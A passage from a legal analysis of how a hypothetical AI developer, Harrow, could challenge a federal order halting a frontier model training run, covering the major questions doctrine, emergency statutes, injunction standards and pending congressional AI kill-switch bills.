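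The statute in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) required the EPA to base pollution limits for power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". The EPA had read this as permission to push the whole country away from coal. The Court disagreed, partly because the provision was obscure and Congress had repeatedly declined to pass a similar program. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the education secretary had tried to cancel about $430 billion of student debt under an emergency power to "waive or modify" loan rules. The government argued that an emergency statute exists to let officials respond to unforeseen events. The Court rejected that argument, which Commerce would almost certainly make about Harrow.

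Very large stakes trigger the doctrine. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a Supreme Court case about tariffs, Justice Brett Kavanaugh's dissent listed four things judges then consider: whether the agency has found a new power in an old statute, how officials read that statute before, whether the subject is within the agency's expertise, and whether the statute's wording is oblique. Justice Neil Gorsuch warned in the same case against using these as a checklist, because an agency can be working in its own field and still lose.

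Most of these signs favor Harrow. The general security statute cited in the order predates large AI models and does not mention computing, and no agency appears to have used it to stop a training run. Expertise is a closer call, because Commerce employs scientists who test AI models, whereas the CDC knew little about housing.

### The vaccine-or-test rule of 2021

One case involved the major questions doctrine, an emergency rule, and very fast court relief. On September 9, 2021, President Biden announced that large employers would have to require their workers to get vaccinated or take weekly tests. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) published the rule on November 5. It covered about 84 million people.

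OSHA's own statute provides for emergency standards that take effect on publication, so the agency did not rely on the APA's good-cause exception. OSHA must show that workers face "grave danger" from harmful substances or "new hazards", and that the standard is necessary to protect them. According to the Supreme Court in *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022), OSHA had used this power nine times before the pandemic. Opponents challenged six of those standards in court, and only one survived in full.

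The statute let opponents of the vaccine rule go straight to the federal appeals courts, and they filed in every region. The Fifth Circuit suspended the rule on November 6, one day after publication, and reaffirmed its stay within a week, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Stays OSHA Vaccination and Testing Standard* (2022). A lottery then sent all the cases to the Sixth Circuit. Its judges split 8–8 over whether the full court should hear the cases first, so they went to a three-judge panel. On December 17 the panel lifted the stay 2–1, reasoning that OSHA could regulate a virus even if people also catch it outside work.

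The Supreme Court heard argument on January 7, 2022, and suspended the rule again six days later by a vote of six to three. OSHA withdrew it on January 26, according to Safety+Health's *Supreme Court halts OSHA’s ETS on COVID-19*. The first stay had lasted about six weeks, and the rule was then in force for about four weeks before the second. A developer that won a stay overnight could lose it just as easily, and might have to stop its run a second time before the Supreme Court ruled.

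The Supreme Court majority accepted that people catch COVID-19 at work, but did not regard it as an occupational hazard in most jobs because people also catch it at home, at school and at sporting events. OSHA had never issued such a broad public health rule in its half century. The Court said OSHA could still write narrower rules, for example for researchers who handle the virus or for unusually crowded workplaces.

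Gorsuch, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, wrote separately to emphasize the major questions doctrine. He noted that Congress had passed several large pandemic laws without authorizing a vaccine mandate, and that the Senate had voted to disapprove this one. The three dissenters thought the rule fit the statute perfectly, because the virus was new and physically harmful and nothing in the text required that workers face the danger only at work.

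OSHA had an express power to act immediately against a grave danger, which Commerce would lack in Harrow's case. OSHA still lost, because the Court thought Congress had given it that power for a different kind of danger. A general statute that mentions emergencies would therefore not be enough for Commerce unless it also covered the danger from an unfinished, unreleased model.

The most useful part of the ruling for a developer may be the Court's refusal to weigh the harms on each side. The government estimated that the rule would save more than 6,500 lives, while states and employers predicted billions of dollars in costs they could not recover. "It is not our role to weigh such tradeoffs," the Court wrote, leaving them to elected officials. A judge who followed that approach and found that Commerce probably had no power over training would not go on to compare the risk of a pathogen with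 the cost of idle chips. In April 2026, by contrast, the D.C. Circuit refused Anthropic a stay based on the balance of harms, without considering whether the designation was lawful.

On the day it blocked OSHA's rule, the Court in *Biden v. Missouri* allowed the vaccine mandate for health workers. The statute behind that mandate did not mention vaccines either, but the health department routinely set infection-control conditions for the facilities involved. So an agency can sometimes take very large actions under a broadly worded statute if they resemble its normal work. Commerce has no similar history of setting safety conditions for AI training.

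Harrow should put this argument first in its emergency motion because a judge can decide it without secret evidence. The Fifth Circuit considered OSHA's rule for only a day before suspending it, whereas the judge in the Virginia wind case waited weeks for classified files.

### The tariff ruling and the divided majority

In 2025, President Trump declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then imposed tariffs on goods from nearly every country. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute that lets the President "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property during an emergency. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that these words do not let him tax imports. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that no earlier President had used IEEPA to impose tariffs. He added that when Congress wants to delegate that power,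 it uses words such as "duty" and usually limits the tariffs' size and duration.

Of the six, only Roberts, Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought ordinary interpretation was enough. She counted 99 combinations of the statute's verbs and objects, such as blocking a transfer or prohibiting a use, and found that none would raise revenue apart from the one in dispute. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented.

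Gorsuch and Barrett also disagree about what the doctrine is. Gorsuch treats it as a rule that protects Congress's power to make laws, so he wants specific statutory language before an agency can claim an extraordinary power. Barrett considers it part of reading a statute in context. She would accept less obvious clues, and she objects to judges choosing a worse reading of a statute because they would rather have Congress decide. For a halt order, Gorsuch would probably want a statute that mentions stopping the development or use of dangerous technology. Barrett might accept one whose structure and history implied that power. Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, concludes that the doctrine's future is far from settled.

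The Trump administration had also argued that the doctrine should not apply to emergency statutes. Roberts responded by quoting Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote in 1952 that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion, but a majority had already rejected the same argument in *Nebraska*.

The case also shows the danger of suing in the wrong court. Learning Resources had won a preliminary injunction from a district court in Washington, but the Supreme Court ordered its case dismissed because only the Court of International Trade could hear it. The Court ruled instead for a second group of plaintiffs, which had sued in the Court of International Trade. A developer could likewise lose an injunction it deserved on the merits if Congress had assigned challenges to halt orders to another court.

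### The argument for a national security exception

Commerce would probably call Harrow's halt a national security measure and argue that the doctrine does not apply. Kavanaugh suggested such an exception in a concurrence in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) and developed it in his tariff dissent. The doctrine rests partly on the assumption that Congress rarely delegates a major power in vague words. Kavanaugh thinks that assumption is wrong for national security and foreign policy, where Congress often writes broadly on purpose so that the President can respond to events. The doctrine also protects limits on how much lawmaking power Congress can delegate, and courts have long applied those limits more loosely in foreign affairs.

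He relied on two older cases. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the main opinion found that Congress had allowed the military to detain an American accused of fighting for the Taliban, even though the law Congress passed after September 11 mentioned only "necessary and appropriate force". In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Court let President Reagan suspend Americans' lawsuits against Iran as part of the deal that freed the embassy hostages, though it admitted that no statute specifically authorized the suspension.

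The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) points out that the tariffs gave Kavanaugh a good test case because the President had used them to pressure other countries. Roberts replied that this did not matter because the government admitted that only Congress can impose tariffs in peacetime. He did not decide how the doctrine applies to other powers that affect foreign relations.

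Gorsuch would relax the doctrine only when the President also has constitutional power of his own, such as commanding the armed forces or negotiating treaties. On that view, *Hamdi* was about waging war, and *Dames & Moore* was about settling claims with a foreign government. He feared that under Kavanaugh's broader exception, officials could avoid the doctrine by describing a policy as foreign affairs. The Court had applied the doctrine to policies on climate change and the pandemic, which also crossed borders.

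Kavanaugh counted at most three justices who would apply the major questions doctrine in foreign affairs. By his count, the three dissenters would not apply it there, and Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson do not accept the doctrine at all. He called the question open. His count offers Commerce little reassurance, because Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson voted against the tariffs anyway. Harrow could win without a majority for the doctrine if enough justices concluded that the statute, on an ordinary reading, does not cover training.

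Harrow would do well under Gorsuch's test. The President has no obvious power of his own to stop a private company's computers in Texas. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Court refused to let President Truman seize the steel mills, even to keep them supplying the military during the Korean War. That ruling would make it difficult for a President to claim an inherent power to shut down a private company's operations.

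The result under Kavanaugh's test is harder to predict. Officials would argue that foreign spies want the model, and Kavanaugh wrote that a measure can concern foreign affairs even if it has large domestic effects. But he also stressed that tariffs do not apply to American goods and that IEEPA expressly deals with foreign threats. An order against an American company's own unfinished model is further from foreign affairs than a tariff is, especially if officials mainly fear that an American would use the model to make a pathogen.

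### What *Loper Bright* adds

Even if the doctrine did not apply, Commerce would need a statute that authorized the halt, and the judge would decide what that statute meant. For 40 years, *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but the Supreme Court overruled it in *Loper Bright*. Brookings' *As technology races forward* criticizes the change for replacing expert agencies with judges who lack technical knowledge.

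Suppose a statute let the Secretary of Commerce take "appropriate measures to protect critical technology from theft". Under *Chevron*, Commerce could have won by showing that these words could reasonably cover stopping a training run. Under *Loper Bright*, it has to persuade the judge that this is the best reading. It still could, because a word like "appropriate" can mean that Congress wanted to leave the choice to the agency. Under the major questions doctrine, Commerce could persuade the judge that its reading is the best one and still lose, if the power is large enough and the words are too general. Kavanaugh described this as the only situation in which the doctrine makes a difference. Barrett would not separate the two steps so sharply, since she uses the doctrine to find the best reading.

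*Loper Bright* also applies to small disputes, so Harrow could rely on it even if a judge thought halting one training run was not a major question. The Court may still make exceptions. According to Law360's *Could A Criminal Sentencing Case Upend Loper Bright?*, Gorsuch worries that deferring to the U.S. Sentencing Commission on its guidelines could leave a "pretty big hole" in the rule, though his colleagues seem less concerned.

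### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to supply the military during the Korean War, and officials used it then to limit civilian use of scarce metals. The Act lets the President put defense orders ahead of other customers' orders and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he considers necessary or appropriate for national defense. An official today might try to use this power on chips, for example by assigning Harrow's cluster to military work for two months, which would stop the training run without any order that mentioned AI safety.

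The wording of the Defense Production Act gives the government a respectable argument. In the tariff case, Roberts distinguished IEEPA from a 1962 trade statute under which the Court had upheld fees on imported oil. He thought the older statute gave the President more discretion than IEEPA does because it let him take the action "he deems necessary". The Defense Production Act has similar language.

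But Congress wrote the Act to get the military more of what it needs, and an order to leave chips idle does not allocate them to anyone. Past practice also favors Harrow, because presidents have mostly used the Act to speed up production. President Biden used it in 2023 to require AI developers to report on their training and safety tests, and President Trump revoked that order in 2025. In February 2026, Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply Claude, which is the opposite of a halt. A court would probably reject a bare order to stop training under the Act. The government would have a much better chance if the military needed the chips and used them, but taking them and leaving them switched off would give Harrow good evidence of pretext.

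The Act exempts its regulations from the APA's rulemaking procedures but not from the APA's chapter on judicial review. Harrow could therefore ask for a section 705 stay, which it might not be able to get against an export control.

### Emergency economic powers and export controls

The tariff ruling does limited damage to IEEPA as a basis for a halt. The Supreme Court found no power to tax in the statute, but the statute does let the President "prevent or prohibit" the "use" of property. He can also block property while an investigation continues, which seems much like a temporary halt. Officials might not need a new emergency declaration, because dozens of earlier ones remain in force.

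The harder requirement for the government is a foreign connection. The threat must come at least in substantial part from outside the United States, and the order must concern property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". A Chinese plan to steal Harrow's model would probably count as a foreign threat, but the model belongs to an American company. Commerce might look for a foreign investor, or a foreign bank that had lent money against the chips, and argue that "any interest" includes theirs. Harrow would reply that the President could then shut down almost any large American business, since most have foreign shareholders or lenders. The major questions doctrine would support that argument, because Congress did not clearly give the President that much control over domestic industry. The government would have a much stronger case if Harrow were training the model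 for a foreign customer.

Export-control law, the basis for the June 2026 order against Anthropic, offers mixed support for an agency that restricts foreign access to a finished model. Commerce has decades of experience controlling technology exports, but it had told companies for years that using software remotely is not an export. Most factors favor the developer when an agency stops training inside the United States, because the statute is mainly about exports and foreign threats.

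Harrow might still lose under export-control law because courts review agency action under that law differently. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency lacks a major power if the statute doesn't mention it. But in the ultra vires review that the D.C. Circuit applied in *Changji Esquel*, the challenger must point to a specific prohibition, so silence helps the agency. Harrow could point out that Roberts asked whether IEEPA authorized the tariffs and did not require the importers to identify a prohibition. The government would say that the Court was not applying the export-control statute, in which Congress removed ordinary APA review.

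### One company or the whole industry

If Commerce ordered every developer to stop training large models for six months, the order would almost certainly raise a major question. In the tariff case, Roberts cited nearly $50 billion at stake in the eviction ban and billions in compliance costs for the power-plant rule, and a moratorium on AI training could easily cost as much. Congress is also debating the subject. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bipartisan bill to let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of catastrophic harm. A pending bill is weaker evidence than Congress's repeated refusals in *West Virginia*, but it suggests that its sponsors do not think the department clearly has this power.

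*Governing AI R&D* (2025) supports requiring developers to get government approval for dangerous models, but predicts that limits on agency rulemaking will be the largest legal obstacle.

Commerce would have a better argument in Harrow's case. It could say that pausing one training run for a few weeks is not a decision of vast national significance. It could add that the Supreme Court left OSHA free to regulate researchers who handle the virus, and that an order based on a test of Harrow's own model is similarly narrow.

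Harrow would answer that a judge should consider the power Commerce is claiming, not just its first use. If the statute lets Commerce stop Harrow, Commerce could stop every other developer too. *Alabama Association of Realtors* supports Harrow here, since the Court considered what else the CDC could do under the same reading. Harrow could also point out that Congress had clearly given OSHA power over dangers at work, so a narrow rule would have fit OSHA's statute, whereas Commerce has no equivalent power over dangerous computing.

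Harrow has the stronger argument here, but a judge might prefer to avoid deciding how important one company's training run is, and could resolve the case by ruling that the statute does not cover training. Commerce would find it harder to call its action narrow if it sent separate letters to all five leading developers, because together the letters would stop most of the work at the frontier.

A halt on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, would be even harder to justify under existing law. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models. The export regulations generally exclude technology that a company has already published. Developers also lose control of the weights once they publish them, as Khawam (2026) explains in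 *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, so even a lawful order to the developer after release would not remove the copies on other people's computers. An agency would therefore have to find clear authority and issue its order before the release.

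## How courts weigh a developer's losses against the claimed danger

A judge who finds that Commerce had no power to halt the run may rule without weighing the harms, as the Supreme Court did with the vaccine-or-test rule. Otherwise the judge has to compare what Harrow would lose under the halt with what the public might suffer without it. Harrow would lose mostly money, and courts are reluctant to treat lost money as irreparable harm.

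### When lost money counts

The D.C. Circuit set out the strictest version of the rule in *Wisconsin Gas Company v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (1985). Three pipeline companies asked it to suspend federal orders that weakened their customers' duty to take or pay for a minimum amount of gas. The companies predicted that customers would buy less, leaving the companies owing their own suppliers for gas they could not use, and that they might never recover the money. The court refused and called the motions an abuse of its time. It held that an injury must be "both certain and great" and must result directly from the order. None of the companies had named a supplier that planned to stop dealing with it. If a company can recover its money later, the loss counts only when it threatens the company's existence. The D.C. Circuit (2025) still applies this test.

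Harrow would stress the word "recover". In the D.C. Circuit's *In re NTE Connecticut* (2022), a power company had won the right to sell electricity from a plant it planned to build. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission canceled that right on January 3, 2022, which also barred the company from an auction on February 7. The court suspended the cancellation three days before the auction. Judge Rao, who later voted against Anthropic, explained that other generators would have won the company's share, that the commission does not generally rerun auctions, and that the company had no other way to recover the income.

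Harrow would argue that its own losses are just as final because the APA does not allow damages. That argument goes further than Rao, who relied on the auction rather than the government's immunity from damages and called the circumstances "unusual". But the D.C. Circuit accepted in April that Anthropic could not recover its losses, and in the eviction case the Supreme Court counted rent that landlords had no guarantee of collecting. Harrow could still lose on this point, because in *National Treasury Employees Union v. Trump (II)* the D.C. Circuit presumed that damages could make up for a union's lost dues, even though the union was suing the government.

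The closest match to the power company's auction would be a deadline that Harrow cannot move. Suppose its lease on the cluster ends on June 30 and the owner has promised the chips to a rival from July 1. A halt in May could then end the run for good, even if Harrow won its case in August.

A small developer might argue that a halt order would put it out of business. It would need bank statements and loan terms showing when it would run out of cash, because the commission in the *NTE* case dismissed as too speculative the claim that its order meant the end of the power plant. A company with billions in revenue could not make this argument about one training run.

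The government might argue that Harrow doesn't need an injunction because it can seek compensation for the halt as a taking of its property, but I would not expect a judge to deny one for that reason. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes for public use, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that courts cannot block a legally authorized taking if the owner can sue for compensation afterward. Harrow's main complaint, however, is that no law authorizes the halt. Harrow would also probably lose a claim for compensation. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Court held that the government owed nothing to the owners of gold mines it had closed during the Second World War to free up miners and equipment for more urgent work. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), it held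 that a 32-month freeze on building was not automatically a taking.

### What a paused run would cost

Judges deciding whether to grant an injunction look ahead, so losses between the hearing and the final ruling matter most. Anthropic's final rulings came 171 and 200 days after it sued. In this example, Harrow's judge expects to rule in 150 days, and the run has at least that long left. Harrow rents 50,000 chips at $2.50 an hour each, or $3 million a day, on a lease it cannot cancel. These inputs are illustrative, though the daily figure falls between the losses that Revolution Wind and Dominion claimed.

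| Loss | Harrow's calculation | Harrow's figure | What a court would probably count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle chips | 150 days × $3 million | $450 million | $225 million, if half the chips can do other work |
| Restarting the run | One day of checks | $3 million | $3 million |
| Lost training progress | None, because engineers saved a copy | $0 | $0 |
| Canceled contract | A customer may leave if the model is late | $40 million | $40 million, if the customer confirms it |
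| Other sales lost to rivals | 150 days × $5 million | $750 million | Little, without evidence from customers |
| Total | | $1.243 billion | About $268 million |

The order stops one run, so a judge would expect Harrow to try to use some of the chips for smaller experiments or for serving its existing models.

Time lost to competitors is probably Harrow's largest real loss and the hardest to prove. Some courts treat the loss of customers as irreparable harm because nobody can put a price on it, but a judge following *Wisconsin Gas* would want more than a sales forecast. Harrow could offer a rival's announced release date, letters from customers who plan to switch, and figures showing how earlier delays affected its sales. It should also check what it has told investors, because the government will quote any statement that undercuts its claim, such as the finance chief saying last month that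 a short delay would not matter.

Even $268 million might not be enough, since the D.C. Circuit gave the military's needs more weight than Anthropic's losses.

### The government's predictions

Both sides in *Winter* predicted harm they could not prove. The Navy had used sonar off southern California for 40 years without a documented injury to a marine mammal there. The environmental groups linked sonar to mass strandings elsewhere, and the Ninth Circuit read the Navy's own figures as an estimate of 564 physical injuries to animals. A district judge let the Navy continue its exercises under six conditions, two of which it challenged. One required ships to turn off their sonar whenever they detected a marine mammal within 2,200 yards. The other required them to reduce sonar power when water conditions carried sound unusually far.

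Senior officers swore that crews could not train realistically under those two conditions. The Ninth Circuit called this speculative because the Navy had never tried them. Chief Justice Roberts answered that this is almost always true when a plaintiff asks a court to change a defendant's conduct. He said the lower courts should have deferred to the officers' "specific, predictive judgments". The Supreme Court threw out both conditions.

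Commerce could use that reasoning against Harrow, since officials can only predict what will happen if the run continues. The burden of proof also helps Commerce, because Harrow has to show that its own injury is likely, while no formal rule requires the government to show that a catastrophe is likely. Roberts also noted that the Navy was not starting a new activity with completely unknown effects, and a frontier training run comes closer to that description. But the Navy wanted to continue its own exercises, while Commerce wants to stop a private company's work.

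The Commerce Department can't rely on the deference courts give military officers, so it would also cite *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had assumed, when licensing power plants, that permanently buried waste would release no radiation. The Supreme Court upheld the assumption, saying that when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science", a court must generally be "at its most deferential".

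The commission had done a great deal to earn that deference. It had collected more than 1,100 pages of prepared testimony and disclosed the main uncertainties, such as water leaking into the burial site. Its staff had estimated the likelihood of various failures and the damage they would do. Commerce, by contrast, would have a one-page order and a day-old test. Its scientists could reliably report what the model did, but predicting whether someone will steal it and use it to grow a pathogen takes different experts.

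*When is Expertise Based Deference Warranted* (2025), published by Harvard's environmental law program, suggests questions a judge could ask, including whether the agency has the relevant expertise, whether it consulted its experts, and whether anyone can trace how it reached its scientific conclusion. The questions concern a dispute over climate regulation, but they would work equally well for a model test.

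### Evidence that only the judge can read

The government may say that its best evidence is classified. Judges can read such evidence privately, without showing it to the developer, and the D.C. Circuit confirmed that power in *Jifry*, a case about two Saudi pilots. The risk is that nobody who sees the evidence knows enough to spot a mistake that would be obvious to Harrow's engineers.

Secrecy does not excuse an agency from giving reasons. In the *NTE* case, the energy commission said it could not explain its decision in detail because much of the evidence was confidential. Rao replied that it could have blacked out the sensitive parts, and that the APA "does not contain a confidentiality loophole". The secrets in that case were commercial, so a court would probably let Commerce withhold more about an AI halt order, but Commerce could still publish a redacted explanation.

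Harrow's lawyers can also give the judge questions to ask officials in private. The judge could ask which version of the model the scientists tested and whether they had removed its safeguards. The judge could also ask whether the scientists already knew how to make the pathogen, and whether they could have gotten the same help from a model already on sale. If the answers are technical, the judge could appoint an independent expert with a security clearance.

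### A small or disputed chance of catastrophe

In 1979 the government asked Judge Robert Warren to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, but he granted the injunction, writing that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information.

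Warren's reasoning supports giving the most weight to the size of the possible harm. A developer's losses are limited, and a catastrophe could be thousands of times larger, so even a small chance of catastrophe might outweigh those losses.

Suppose officials fear an attack that would kill a million people. They estimate a 2 percent chance that someone steals Harrow's model before the final ruling, a 1 percent chance that the thief then attempts an attack that would have been impossible without the model, and a 5 percent chance that such an attempt succeeds on that scale. Multiplied together, these give a 1 in 100,000 chance, or 10 deaths on average. At about $13 million per life, a figure the Transportation Department has used, the expected cost is $130 million, roughly half of Harrow's provable losses.

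If officials double the first estimate and triple the last, the expected cost rises to $780 million, and Harrow loses the comparison. If they keep the original estimates but assume a billion deaths, it rises to $130 billion, which no developer's losses could match. The main objection to Warren's approach is that officials could justify halting almost any model by describing a worse disaster.

Two men sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit held that their speculative fear of future harm did not entitle them to sue. Courts would take the government's claim of danger more seriously because it has scientists and intelligence agencies that private citizens lack, but it should have to show the court what they found.

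A judge could start by asking officials to defend each step separately. For the theft, they could describe Harrow's security and any known attempts to break in. For the attack, they could compare the model with those already available, as Anthropic did in the June 2026 export dispute. Repeated tests and a fair account of disagreement among experts would strengthen the claim. Officials should also explain whether the danger arises during training or only after release. They should say what result would persuade them to lift the halt, because if no result would, they are asking for a permanent ban.

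The size of the possible harm is a good reason to keep a halt in place for a week or two while officials gather this evidence, but not to keep it until the final ruling if they still cannot explain how the harm would happen.

### What weakens a developer's request

On May 7, 2026, Minnesota enacted a ban on AI tools that "nudify" photos of real people, to take effect on August 1. Elon Musk's company xAI, whose Grok model can edit images, sued on July 27 and asked for a temporary restraining order two days later. Judge Donovan Frank of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota denied the request on July 31 in *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026), reasoning that a company that waits nearly three months probably does not face immediate harm. He had asked the two sides to agree to keep things as they were until a hearing, but they could not.

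On September 4, Judge Frank refused xAI a preliminary injunction against Minnesota's AI nudification ban. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes him as saying that xAI would have acted sooner if it had "genuinely feared irreparable harm". He also thought the balance of harms strongly favored the state. Within days he refused to block the law during the appeal (Miller, 2026, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*).

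Despite xAI's delay, the Eighth Circuit blocked the law on October 2 while the appeal continued, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so it is unclear whether the judges disagreed with Frank about the delay. In February the same court had ruled against a state legislator who waited 16 months to challenge a ban on election deepfakes. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) quotes the court as saying her delay undercut the usual "sense of urgency".

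Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) criticized Frank's first ruling, noting that companies often challenge a law just before it takes effect and that penalties of $500,000 per violation made the danger to xAI look immediate. The criticism is fair, but xAI could have avoided the problem by suing in May. As it was, the law applied for two months.

Harrow had five hours' notice, so it could hardly face the same objection about delay if it sued on Saturday. If it tried to negotiate first, it should keep dated letters to explain the wait, as Revolution Wind did. Delay can also hurt the government. In a Fourth Circuit case, Judge DeAndrea Gist Benjamin wrote that officials could not claim irreparable harm from an injunction they had left unchallenged for a year. If Commerce had known about Harrow's test result for a month, Harrow would make the same argument.

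A developer's own warnings may damage its case more than a delay. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. If Harrow's chief executive had signed it, the government would cite it prominently in its brief. Harrow could answer that a general warning about the technology is not evidence about this model. A judge should be slow to hold such warnings against a developer, because doing so would lead companies to stop giving them.

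A specific promise is harder to explain away. If Harrow promised in its published safety policy to pause any model that gives workable help with a pathogen, the judge will ask why it did not pause this one. Harrow would need evidence that the government's test differs from its own, or that Harrow had already added the protections its policy requires.

### Relief between a halt and a full restart

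A judge can lift part of a halt and leave the rest in force. In *Winter*, the first injunction banned the sonar outright, and the Ninth Circuit sent the case back for a narrower one. The new injunction set six conditions, and the Navy accepted four of them, including a 12-mile buffer along the coast and extra lookouts.

Harrow could propose its own conditions, such as disconnecting the cluster from the internet, limiting who can copy the model, letting government scientists test it every week, and stopping training if the model exceeds an agreed test score. The judge could then suspend the ban on training but leave a ban on release in force. Harrow should offer these terms in its first motion, because they make the remaining danger look smaller. They would not help much if officials swore that no security measure could protect the model, since *Winter* makes it risky for a judge to reject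 that kind of prediction.

If the judge thinks even monitored training is too dangerous, Harrow could ask to keep testing the saved copy during the pause. That would let its engineers work on the safeguards and collect evidence for the next hearing.

The security (bond) that Harrow would post is less useful, because it could pay for monitors but could not make up for deaths from a pathogen. A large bond might also keep a small developer from getting relief it deserves. Harrow gets no similar protection, because an agency does not post a bond when it issues a halt order.

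Judges can also make relief temporary and change it when the facts change. The court in the *NTE* case suspended the energy commission's order on February 4, 2022, and lifted the suspension on March 2 because changed circumstances had made it unfair. A judge could similarly let Harrow train for two weeks at a time and require a new test before each extension.

An expedited trial would reduce the harm from a wrong ruling on the injunction, whichever side it favored. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65 lets a judge combine the injunction hearing with the trial, which makes sense if the main dispute is over what a statute means. With a final ruling in 30 days instead of 150, Harrow would spend $45 million on idle chips under the halt, rather than $225 million. If the judge had let the run continue, the public would be at risk for less time.

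## The view that Congress should write the emergency power

Harrow and Commerce would spend much of their lawsuit arguing over statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes. Supporters of a new law want Congress to specify when an official may halt an AI model and to set deadlines for a hearing and court review.

If Congress wrote the emergency power, Commerce would no longer lose on the ground that no statute mentions training. Harrow would know in advance what kind of danger could bring an order and how to get it lifted. The judge would have Congress's decision on how much danger justifies a halt, the kind of tradeoff the Supreme Court declined to make in the vaccine-or-test case.

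Rozenshtein reached a similar conclusion after the June export letter. He argued that if Washington is going to switch frontier models on and off, Congress has to supply standards and a defined process. He noted that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for such a framework days before the letter arrived. Amodei wrote that "the government should have the power to block or deter deployment" of a model if a third-party assessment found its risks unacceptable, and he also wanted "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Amodei was writing about deployment, so his proposal would not necessarily cover Harrow's training run.

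The administration's system for reviewing models strengthens the argument for a statute, because a developer can hardly challenge a standard it has not seen. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) pointed out in October that the government had not published its framework, which left it unclear which models it covered.

### The bills in Congress

| Bill | What would trigger a halt | Who decides | Status in early December 2026 |
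|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A serious incident, such as loss of control | Secretary of Homeland Security | Introduced in the House July 23 |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Secretary of Commerce | Introduced in the House in July, since revised |
| SAFE AI Act | "Serious and immediate danger", in a sponsor's words | Secretary of Commerce | Discussion draft |
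| MONITOR Act | No release without approval | A new regulator in Commerce | Introduced in the Senate December 3 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress itself bans superintelligence and pauses advanced development | A new Cabinet-level agency enforces the ban | Announced September 23 |

None of these bills is law. Any that are not enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

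The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the technical means to slow or shut down their models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that a company that defied a shutdown order could face a penalty of $20 million a day. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that the covered incidents include a loss of control and unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Harrow's model has done neither, since government scientists got dangerous help from it in a deliberate test. The bill would probably not reach Harrow unless the agency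 writing the detailed rules defined an incident very broadly.

The SAFE AI Act looks more useful to Commerce. Its sponsors promise due process and "targeted emergency authority" to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The Secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately, while most of the bill's other measures would take effect only after 18 months, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Until then, the Secretary might have to judge models without the government safety standards the bill calls for, so a developer could more easily argue that an early order was arbitrary.

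Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, whose introduction Targeted News Service reported on December 3, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A developer can carry on if a court suspends a halt order, but it would still lack approval if the court suspended a refusal. It would have to ask the judge to order the approval itself, which judges rarely do at the start of a case. The requirement applies to release, so Harrow could apparently keep training while it waited.

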